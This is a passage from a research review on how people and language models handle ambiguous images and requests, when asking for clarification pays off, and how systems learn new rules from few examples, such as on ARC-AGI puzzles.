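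A model may also contain information about both readings while its answer mentions only one. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) collected 40 captions from one LLaVA model for each of 83 ambiguous figures. For 38 figures, the captions clearly favoured one reading. For another ten, at least 95% of the captions named neither reading (for example, "a wireframe drawing of a cube" for the Necker cube). When Agate asked the model to choose between two readings of each of these ten figures, it always chose one. On the three Necker cubes, its choices split almost evenly.

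Agate then searched the part of the model that processes the image for activity linked to each reading. Of the 69 figures that allowed this test, 50 activated both readings, including all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit. Artificially strengthening the rabbit activity changed the caption to a rabbit for up to a third of the duck-rabbits. The same method never made the model describe an ambiguous portrait as either a young or an old woman. Agate concludes that the model settles on a reading mainly in its language part. This fits Panagopoulou and colleagues' finding that models with the same visual training but different language models often had different preferences.

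The figure of 50 out of 69 is weaker evidence than it seems. Agate counted the rabbit reading as active if it exceeded its median level in ordinary pictures of ducks. About half of those pictures exceed that median by definition, so many unambiguous ducks would also count as showing both animals. The result for the 12 duck-rabbits is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a single model.

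### Ambiguous sentences in Chinese

Language models often fail when asked directly whether a sentence is ambiguous. Mo and colleagues built a set of 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases, of which 2,414 are ambiguous because of their grammar. One example can mean either "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener". Twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families were right between 43% and 63% of the time when they had to answer with one word. Only two models beat the 58% they would have scored by answering "unambiguous" every time.

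Many of the models gave nearly the same answer to everything. Reasoning step by step made their answers more balanced, but the reasoning revealed other problems. Qwen3-32B sometimes saw only one reading. At other times it described two and then dismissed one as less natural, so it had found the ambiguity but judged which meaning was more likely instead of whether both were possible. It also called a sentence about "scientific evidence" ambiguous because the term is broad. Breadth is closer to vagueness, in which a word has one meaning with unclear limits, as "tall" does.

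Mo and colleagues also tested ambiguity indirectly. They had models translate each sentence into English 50 times, grouped the translations by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. The table shows the results for one phrase before and after instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests). Not every row adds up to 100% because some translations fell into other groups.

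| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 0% | 100% |

After tuning, two models always chose the first reading and two always chose the second, so their combined answers look like those of an evenly divided population even though no single model's answers showed any uncertainty.

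Mo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models overconfident and that untuned models capture ambiguity better. The second conclusion is less certain, because the untuned models' translations also varied more for clear sentences. On the new dataset, entropy was 19% to 24% higher for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones in the untuned models, and 16% to 39% higher in the tuned ones. Tuning made translations much more uniform overall, but the relative difference between ambiguous and clear sentences remained.

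Translating also usually requires choosing one meaning, so a human translator who always wrote "protect the owner's cat" might still be well aware of the other.

### When several readings become one

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model gives a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which a state law had prohibited. The district could have reviewed each book itself and argued about the difficult cases.

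People and institutions also often settle on a single meaning, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one to be useful. They argue that models are different because so many people question the same system, tend to treat its answer as final, and have no procedure for appealing it. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments to measure how often choosing one meaning causes harm. If it does, a system could reduce the variety of readings in use even while giving everyone a defensible answer.

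Sometimes people want to keep several readings open. In the party game Dixit, one player gives a clue to a surreal picture, and the others try to pick that picture out from a group of cards. The clue-giver scores only if some players succeed and others fail, so a good clue suggests the right card without ruling out the rest.

*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) compared clues from human players with clues from six open models on the same 350 sets of five cards. For one picture, the human clue was "Let it go", a reference to the film *Frozen*, and three of the four other players found the card. GLM-4.6V-Flash's clue, "A woman in a long blue cloak", fitted only one card. Gemma 3's clue, "Lost in wintry contemplation", was more ambiguous.

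Two Gemini models rated each clue from 1 (too vague) to 3 (too specific), with 2 as the ideal. On a sample of 150 clues, their ratings matched those of a five-person panel about as well as the panel members' ratings matched one another. Each model played once given only the rules and once with added advice to consider how the other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative language.

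| Clue-giver | Rules only | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.01 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Kimi-VL | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 2.70 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.86 | 2.43 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.87 | 2.42 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.96 | 2.21 |

With only the rules, every model's clues were too specific. Adding a paragraph of advice helped all the models, and Gemma almost matched people. The advice removed much of the problem, which suggests that the models' default style was part of the cause. Figurative language alone was not enough, since GLM's clues with the advice were more figurative than people's but still too specific on average.

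The advice made almost no difference to the use of cultural references. Raters judged that 43% of the human clues relied on cultural knowledge, compared with about 4% of the models' clues. The set-up may explain some of this gap, because people chose which card to play, often with a clue already in mind, while each model had to describe a card it was given. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Kommers and colleagues think larger models could probably manage this version of the game, and suggest adding more cards to make it harder.

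## What do people and models do when a request is unclear?

A person or model that notices a request has more than one meaning still has to choose how to respond. Suppose someone asks an assistant on a Monday whether a museum is open "next Friday", which could mean that week's Friday or the one after. The assistant can answer for the more likely date, answer for both dates, say which date it is assuming, or ask which one the person means.

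### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the likelier reading has a probability of 0.7, and a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering for the likelier date then has an expected value of 0.7. A question that settles the matter raises this to 1, minus the cost of the question, so asking pays when it costs less than 0.3. More generally, if p is the probability of the likeliest reading and L is how much worse a wrong answer is than a right one, a question pays when:

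cost of asking < (1 − p) × L

The right-hand side is the expected value of perfect information. A wrong answer that sends someone across the country to a closed museum might be worth −5 instead of 0. L is then 6, and a question is worth asking if it reduces the total value by no more than 1.8.

This compares asking only with a silent guess. The table adds the other two options, with invented costs.

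| Response | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the likelier date | None | 0.70 |
| Answer for both dates | 0.15 for reading a longer answer | 0.85 |
| Ask first | 0.10 for every request | 0.90 |
| Answer and state the assumption | 0.20, but only if the user has to correct it | 0.94 |

Stating the assumption works best here because the user has to correct the assistant only three times in ten. But this works only if the user notices the mistake in time. If an assistant deletes the wrong files before stating its assumption, the result is no better than if it had guessed silently.

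The calculation also needs a realistic probability. A model that gives 99% to a reading whose probability is really 70% would put the value of asking at 0.01 and almost never ask. The tuned models of Mo and colleagues translated an ambiguous phrase the same way every time, which suggests that such overconfidence is a real risk.

### How people ask

People often interrupt conversations to fix problems of hearing or understanding, a practice linguists call repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation between friends and relatives in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 requests for repair, about one every 1.4 minutes.

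Nearly all the requests for clarification took one of three forms. "Huh?" leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong, "Who?" points to the missing part, and "She had a boy?" offers a guess for the speaker to confirm. According to *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?*, a word like "huh?" exists in roughly the same form in 31 languages. But people generally chose the most specific form they could, even though this meant more work for them and less for the speaker. They used "huh?" mainly when noise, overlapping speech or another activity got in the way.

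The question and its answer together were on average about as long as the remark that caused the trouble, so asking face to face takes little time. Asking can be less effective in writing, where the other person may never reply. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that Reddit users often started repairs that nobody completed. If only half of an assistant's questions got a reply and it had to guess the rest of the time, the question about the museum would be worth 0.15 instead of 0.3.

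The figure of one request every 1.4 minutes includes misheard words, so it doesn't measure how often people ask about ambiguous requests. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues studied more directly when people choose to ask. In their first experiment, 125 people read scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The customer either almost certainly wanted one type of drink or was equally likely to want either of two. When eight drinks were on offer, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure, but with four they tended to list everything instead.

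That fits the decision theory, because a safe alternative limits how much asking a question can help. In the model Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted to the answers, listing everything carried a penalty of about 0.11 with four drinks and 0.32 with eight, on a scale where a short, relevant answer scores 1. Asking the customer could therefore gain at most 0.11 at the bar with four drinks.

In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways to an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The rating for asking was about 20 points higher, out of 100, with two cabinets than with one. A third cabinet made no difference, although it raises the chance of guessing wrong from a half to two thirds. People were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but this effect was smaller.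 They seem to ask once there is any real doubt, without calculating how much. However, these were ratings of imagined situations, and people may ask less when a friend is actually waiting.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compares how well models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask about them. The study used 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows six of the models.

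| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Apart from GPT-4, the models identified 55% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately, and most asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

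The gap is real, but the models recognized ambiguity less well than the paper's title implies. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones. With both kinds of question weighted equally, the best model was right about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. One of the two tests also defined ambiguity and told the model to look for it, while the other told it to answer, which may have discouraged questions.

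Su and Cardie blame the rewards used in training. Developers reward models for responses that people rate as helpful, and if raters prefer an answer over a clarifying question, models learn not to express uncertainty. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the rewards or comparing models before and after such training. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's requests for help improved when the model was rewarded for well-placed questions. Rewards can therefore increase useful questions, though this does not prove that the usual rewards had suppressed them. The paper also points out that many tests give the same score to an agent that guesses correctly by luck and one that would have asked.

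More recent models ask more often when they work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing details and a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a newer OpenAI model had to filter bank records without knowing whose they were, and it asked, "Which company should I identify transactions for". An Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that on complex tasks the company's coding agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. The near-zero rates in Su and Cardie's study are therefore a poor guide to how often the agents of late 2026 ask, although the tasks were also very different.

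### Answering before the details arrive

People often explain what they want over several messages, so a model can also go wrong by answering too soon. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three.

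In more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The rewording did not cause the drop, because the models did almost as well as normal when they received all the pieces in a single message. When the pieces were spread over several messages, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

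On the programming and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9 out of 100, while those that waited until the final fifth averaged 64.4. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, since models may have waited longer on problems they were going to solve anyway. Better evidence comes from a different experiment, in which GPT-4o scored 91% with all the pieces of a request in one message and 59% when they arrived separately. When the user repeated every piece in a final message, it scored 77%. It had all the information by then, so something earlier in the conversation, probably its own premature answers, was still lowering its score.

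The problem persists in newer models. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 among other models, found that performance dropped by up to about 30% when users changed their minds partway through. But training can largely fix the original problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% of their score on mathematics problems when they received the problems in pieces, and further training recovered between 75% and all of the loss.

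### People and models on the same requests

Laban and Hayashi did not test people, so their results do not show that a person would do better with the same scattered details. People can also be slow to give up a first interpretation, as Rafetseder and colleagues found with drawings that gradually changed from one animal into another. Su and Cardie did not test whether people would have asked about "Who played Annie?" either. People labelled the questions as ambiguous, and Su and Cardie assumed that a helpful assistant would ask about them.

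*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared people and models on the same requests. It used 100 conversations from the building game Minecraft, in which an "architect" who could see a target structure told a "builder" where to place coloured blocks. The researchers gave models each conversation up to a chosen point and compared the models' replies with what the human builder had done.

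The human builders asked for clarification at least once in 77% of the conversations. Their questions were mostly about missing details of the task, such as "what color blocks?", and hardly ever about phrases that could refer to more than one thing. On 16 instructions with an ambiguous reference to something in the scene, such as "the red end", the human builders asked no questions that addressed the ambiguity. Llama 3.3 70B asked five such questions, and the other models asked between none and three.

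Sometimes a question would have saved work. When one architect mentioned "the previous one", the human builder guessed wrong and had to redo part of the structure, whereas a model asked which block the architect meant. Human builders also often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which the models never did. Placing blocks and then checking is close to stating an assumption, and it makes sense when blocks are easy to remove.

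The evidence that models ask more about ambiguous references is weak. The instructions said the model "MUST include a question" if anything was unclear, and the people had no such rule. The counts are also very small. The study is better evidence about people, who left most of the ambiguous phrases unresolved because resolving them would not have helped with the task.

### Giving an answer to each reading

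A model can answer every reasonable interpretation of an unclear request instead of guessing one or asking the user to clarify. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. In one of their examples, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers.

The model reasons about what the request could mean, then writes up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. Software compares these answers with the correct ones and calculates a reward. For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of correct answers that the model found, so giving only one of the two film lists scores 0.5. For a clear request, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct, so giving a right answer and an unnecessary one also scores 0.5. The model produces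 16 responses to each request, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward depends only on the answers, so nobody has to write out the interpretations in advance.

The table shows how often the model found every correct answer to an ambiguous request. The last column gives the best result from two much larger Qwen models, which received the same instructions but no extra training.

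| Test | Before training | After training | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA (questions about a passage) | 45.5% | 61.0% | 50.4% |
| Ambrosia (database requests) | 3.8% | 74.1% | 18.3% |
| AmbiQT (database requests from a dataset not used in training) | 9.3% | 49.1% | 38.2% |

People who checked a sample of the interpretations found that about 90% matched the answers beside them. The trained model's main weakness is that it gives too many answers. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of its answers were correct, about the same as before training. The reward may be partly responsible, because it never penalises extra answers to ambiguous requests, and three quarters of the training examples were ambiguous.

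Saparina and Lapata also report that their model's answers were more similar to the correct ones than those of an earlier system that asks clarifying questions (83.0 versus 75.1). The two systems used different underlying models, so this is not good evidence that listing answers works better than asking.

### Ambiguity for a particular model

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that the right response also depends on what the model knows. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both answers has a reason to ask which film the user means, while a model that knows only one has no alternative to offer. Tang and colleagues call the full set of valid answers "world ambiguity" and the part that a given model can supply "model ambiguity".

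Their method, CircleClar, estimates the second set by checking whether each answer leads back to itself:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers several times, and the software merges those that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?"
3. The model answers this new question several times.
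4. The software keeps the original answer if it is the most common reply and appears often enough.

Suppose the threshold is 70%. If the model replies "Sterling Holloway" nine times out of ten, the software keeps that answer. If the model also suggested another actor but gives that name only three times out of ten, the software removes it. The model should then say it doesn't know if no answers are left, answer if one is left, and ask a clarifying question if there are more.

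Tang and colleagues tested four models on three sets of questions and compared the recovered answers with those each model could give when given a clear version of the question. CircleClar matched them best in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set. It helped smaller models most, because they more often suggested answers that they could not reproduce. For GPT-5.5 on database requests, asking once for all plausible answers worked slightly better. CircleClar also did best in most settings at choosing whether to answer, ask or say it didn't know, but the researchers defined the correct choice by the same rule that CircleClar follows.

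That rule can give the user a wrong answer. Under it, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking, even to someone who has just watched the 1967 one. If the model said which film it had assumed, that person could spot the mistake. The method also cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently, and it ignores interpretations that a model recognises but cannot answer. An assistant with a search engine would still have a reason to ask about these, because it could look up the other film once it knew which one the user meant.

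### When is a guess better?

One objection to asking for clarification is that constant questions annoy people and a good guess is often more useful. Over half of the questions in Natural Questions, the collection from which AmbigQA comes, have several plausible answers, and an assistant that asked about all of them would be exhausting. An assistant that misjudged ambiguity would also ask needless questions. If GPT-4o had asked whenever it judged one of Su and Cardie's 1,000 questions ambiguous, it would have asked about roughly 725, including 263 that were clear. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that questions also delay action and can make the person asking look incompetent.

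This is a good reason not to ask about every ambiguity, but it doesn't rule out asking when the ambiguity matters. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to judge when a question is worthwhile. The agent asked questions for about 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right choice in about 84% of all cases, including instructions that were already complete. Other methods asked at a similar rate but chose much less accurately, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent judges when to ask.

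For the museum, one sentence covering both Fridays would probably be better than a question. An agent about to delete files should ask even if it is fairly confident, because if a mistake is a hundred times as bad as asking a question, asking is worthwhile until the agent is 99% sure. It should also ask early if the answer affects the rest of the work. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, when it might already have done a lot of work on the wrong assumption.

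## Who learns a new rule better from a few examples?

The best-known tests of learning a new rule from a few examples are ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, from 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and produce exactly the right result. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, and that solving them takes only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as objects and simple counting.

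Until 2024, people were far better at these puzzles than machines. By December 2026, the best systems scored well above the average person.

### Two rules for one puzzle

A puzzle might use a grid with five rows, numbered from the top. In both examples, a blue square starts in row 3 and ends in row 5. In the new grid, it starts in row 1. The rules "drop to the bottom" and "move down two rows" both fit the examples, but the first puts the square in row 5 and the second puts it in row 3.

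Most people would probably choose "drop to the bottom", because it resembles a falling object and explains why the square stopped where it did. It is also simpler, since the other rule needs a particular number. Suppose a solver begins by thinking that a drop to the bottom and a move of fixed distance are equally likely, and that the distance could just as well be one, two, three or four rows. The drop then starts with a probability of 1/2 and a move of exactly two rows with 1/8. The examples eliminate the other distances, which leaves:

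P(drop to the bottom) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 80%

A solver with two attempts could submit both answers. A third example, in which the square went from row 2 to row 5, would settle the question. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, built a check like this into the software that made their practice puzzles. For most puzzles, the software required that up to eight similar rules, and every rule that differed from the correct one in a single element, fail on at least two of the puzzle's six pairs. Some other rule could still fit, because the software checked only a limited list.

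### How well do people do?

The two commonly cited scores on ARC-AGI-2, 100% for people and about 60% for the average person, use different baselines.

| Human baseline | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64% | About 60% |
| Two individual testers | 97% and 98% | – |
| Puzzles solved by someone in the group | 100%, by the same two testers | 100%, each by at least two people |

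For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The 100% human score therefore results from how the puzzles were selected and is not a score that anyone achieved. If ten people tried ten puzzles and only two people solved each one, the group would score 100% by this measure, while the average person would score 20%.

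The 60% comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that about 75% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it. An average over people can differ from an average over puzzles, especially if people attempt different numbers of puzzles. Any average that includes the easier public practice puzzles would also overstate how well people do on the hidden puzzles used to score machines. Elsewhere, the survey lists human performance as 100% on every version of the test, which makes the human lead look much larger than it was for an average person.

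The average for ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 1,729 online workers. With three attempts at each puzzle, the workers averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on the harder public evaluation set. Vahdati and colleagues give 77% for the evaluation set, which is much closer to the 76% for the training set. The two testers who scored 97% and 98% worked on a different, private set, so the gap between them and the online workers may be partly due to differences between the puzzles.

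### How machines caught up

Vahdati and colleagues write that machine scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gives a higher figure of 33% for the best score before its 2024 contest, but even that is about half the average person's score.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARChitects, offline | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, offline | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
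| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-1 | 96% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, offline | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the offline systems had no internet access and 12 hours on four fairly modest graphics chips to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or about three minutes per puzzle. According to ARC Prize, the 2025 winner cost $0.20 per puzzle, whereas Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62. The commercial systems were therefore far ahead for most of this period partly because they could use more computing.

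That gap has now closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set for the contest. The winning score is still below the 100% that groups of people achieved between them, but that figure counts every puzzle at least two people solved, and few individuals, if any, would match it.

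In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues argued that every type of system did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 because machines were fundamentally weak at combining rules. Later results make this explanation hard to defend, at least for puzzles of this kind.

### Training on the puzzle's own examples

Test-time training produced the winning entries of 2024 and 2025. Nguyen and Trinh describe how NVARC's system, a language model with four billion weights that writes out grids as text, solves a puzzle:

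1. The software makes 128 altered copies of the examples by rotating and reflecting the grids, swapping their colours and changing the order of the examples.
2. It trains a small set of extra weights on these copies, which takes between three and 15 minutes on one chip.
3. It shows the model the new grid in 16 versions, again rotated, reflected or recoloured.
4. For each version, it searches for every answer to which the model gives a probability above 20%. There can be at most four.
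5. It turns the answers back to the original position and colours, tests how probable the model finds each one in eight fresh versions, and submits the best two.

The altered copies preserve the puzzle's logic. If we turn every grid in the blue-square puzzle on its side, the square moves to a side edge instead of the bottom, but it still moves as far as it can. A model that has learned the rule should give the same answer in every version, while a mistake caused by how the grid is written out may appear in only one or two.

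The ranking relies on this consistency:

score = number of times the search found the answer − average of −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole answer in one of the fresh versions. An answer that the search found 12 times, with an average of 0.5 for the last term, scores 11.5. An answer it found three times scores at most 3, even if the model gives it a high probability.

Direct evidence on how much the extra training helps is limited. In a small test by Nguyen and Trinh, the training raised the number of artificial puzzles the model solved from two to six out of 30, and its correct answers on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from two to three out of 18.

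### Writing and checking programs

Another method is to write the rule as a computer program. A language model writes a program based on the examples, and the software runs it on each one to check whether it produces the right grid. If it doesn't, the model uses the errors to revise the program, or combines parts of several attempts. Once a program reproduces every example, the software runs it on the new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* describes one system that wrote its candidate rules in ordinary language and another, by Eric Pang, that wrote them in Python.

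Pang's system also keeps promising programs in a library and shows the model the best one when it starts a new attempt, so work on one puzzle can help with another. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that the system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

Checking programs this way catches many mistakes, but it can't resolve ambiguity. A program that moves the blue square down two rows would pass both examples and still give the wrong answer if the intended rule was to drop it to the bottom.

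Commercial reasoning models do something similar in words, by proposing a rule, checking it against the examples and trying again. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A harness, which is software that runs around the model, can add more rounds of checking. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

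How a team runs a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of the open model Qwen3.8-27B from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by managing its thinking time better and having it write a program as a second answer. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the same model with no overall time limit and 22.8% when it was set to think only briefly. The low starting score was therefore largely due to too little time. People similarly recognised rotated objects poorly when they saw them for only 40 milliseconds.

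Nguyen and Trinh's best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a tool for checking programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from the same model under the same limits and reached 87.22%. In Frieder's system, several agents write and test programs separately, and a later step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and attributes the score to many such choices together.

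### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

Before 2024, much of the debate about rule learning in language models was about letter-string puzzles. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet and answer "ijl", but "ijd" also fits if the rule is to replace the last letter with "d".

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems, including letter strings. The ordinary alphabet appears constantly in a language model's training data, so GPT-3's success might have reflected familiarity more than reasoning. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore gave people and GPT models similar problems using reordered alphabets. If the alphabet begins "k f b q m t" and "kfb" changes to "kfq", then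 "fbq" should change to "fbm". People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did much worse.

Webb and colleagues replied that the altered alphabets also required the models to track positions in a long list, which the models were bad at. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve these problems too. This suggests that GPT-4 could infer the rule but had trouble carrying it out, an example of Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. However, people managed without code, though they could look back at the alphabet and count along it.

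These results are for models from 2022 and 2023. The tool GPT-4 needed to do well is now a standard part of systems like Frieder's, so a test that forbids it would be a poor measure of how agents in 2026 perform in practice.

### People and a network learn the same language

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught people and a small network the same invented language, in which words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. For example, "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "wif" a green one. "Dax fep" meant three red circles, and "lug kiki wif" meant a green circle followed by a blue one.

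A learner could infer from such examples that "fep" repeats a colour three times and "kiki" reverses the order. It then had to combine the rules in new phrases such as "lug fep kiki wif", which means a green circle followed by three blue ones.

The 25 people got about 81% of the new phrases right, and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake, such as translating each word into one circle from left to right. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers deliberately included such mistakes in the network's training answers.

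The network could learn the test language through in-context learning because it had already been trained on about 100,000 similar languages in which the same words had different meanings. This training is called meta-learning because it teaches the network how to learn a new language from a few examples. The experiment shows that an ordinary type of neural network can combine new rules about as well as people, which critics had doubted since the 1980s. But it doesn't show that the network learns as efficiently as a person, since the people in the experiment hadn't practised on any such languages.

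### Does practice explain the scores?

The same objection applies to the grid puzzles. Before the test, NVARC's model had trained on 3.26 million samples made from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them artificial, so critics could argue that it was recognising familiar rules rather than learning new ones. Most people can solve a fair number of these puzzles the first time they see one.

Defenders of the test reply that the scoring puzzles are hidden and have their own rules. This is a strong answer to the charge of memorisation, particularly for the offline contest. Half of its 240 hidden puzzles are "semi-private": ARC Prize has also used them to test commercial models over the internet, so some could have leaked. The winner scored 91.25% on the other half, which has never left the foundation's control.

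Even when puzzles are kept hidden, a system may still benefit from having practised the rules they are built from. For example, a system that has often seen squares drop to the bottom and large shapes change colour may only need to notice that a new puzzle combines the two.

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest that a large amount of practice isn't enough by itself. They created 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules, but no version of NVARC's model trained on them did better on the hidden puzzles than one trained only on real puzzles. Further training on the much smaller set of public ARC puzzles raised the model's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. The artificial puzzles differed from real ones in several ways, including that every input grid contained six colours and each rule applied its steps in a fixed order. Practice seems to help when it resembles the test. This partly supports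 the critics, since the public and hidden puzzles are of the same kind.

Machines can learn some new rules without massive practice. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains on one puzzle at a time, for about 20 minutes each. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 4% in ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network and instead searches for the shortest rule that accounts for the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30 seconds of computing each. The program did not have to learn what an object is, because its designers had built in ways of recognising common patterns. Both systems remain far below the average person and the winners of 2026.

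Chollet and colleagues argue that the reasoning of current AI depends on how well its training data covers a subject, while human reasoning is not limited in the same way. This may understate how much people rely on experience, since they have spent years watching objects fall, collide and disappear behind one another before they see their first grid. In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills given its existing knowledge and experience. By that definition, a machine that scores 91.25% does not necessarily learn better than a person who scores 60%, because they started with different preparation.

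## Who learns an unfamiliar game in fewer actions?

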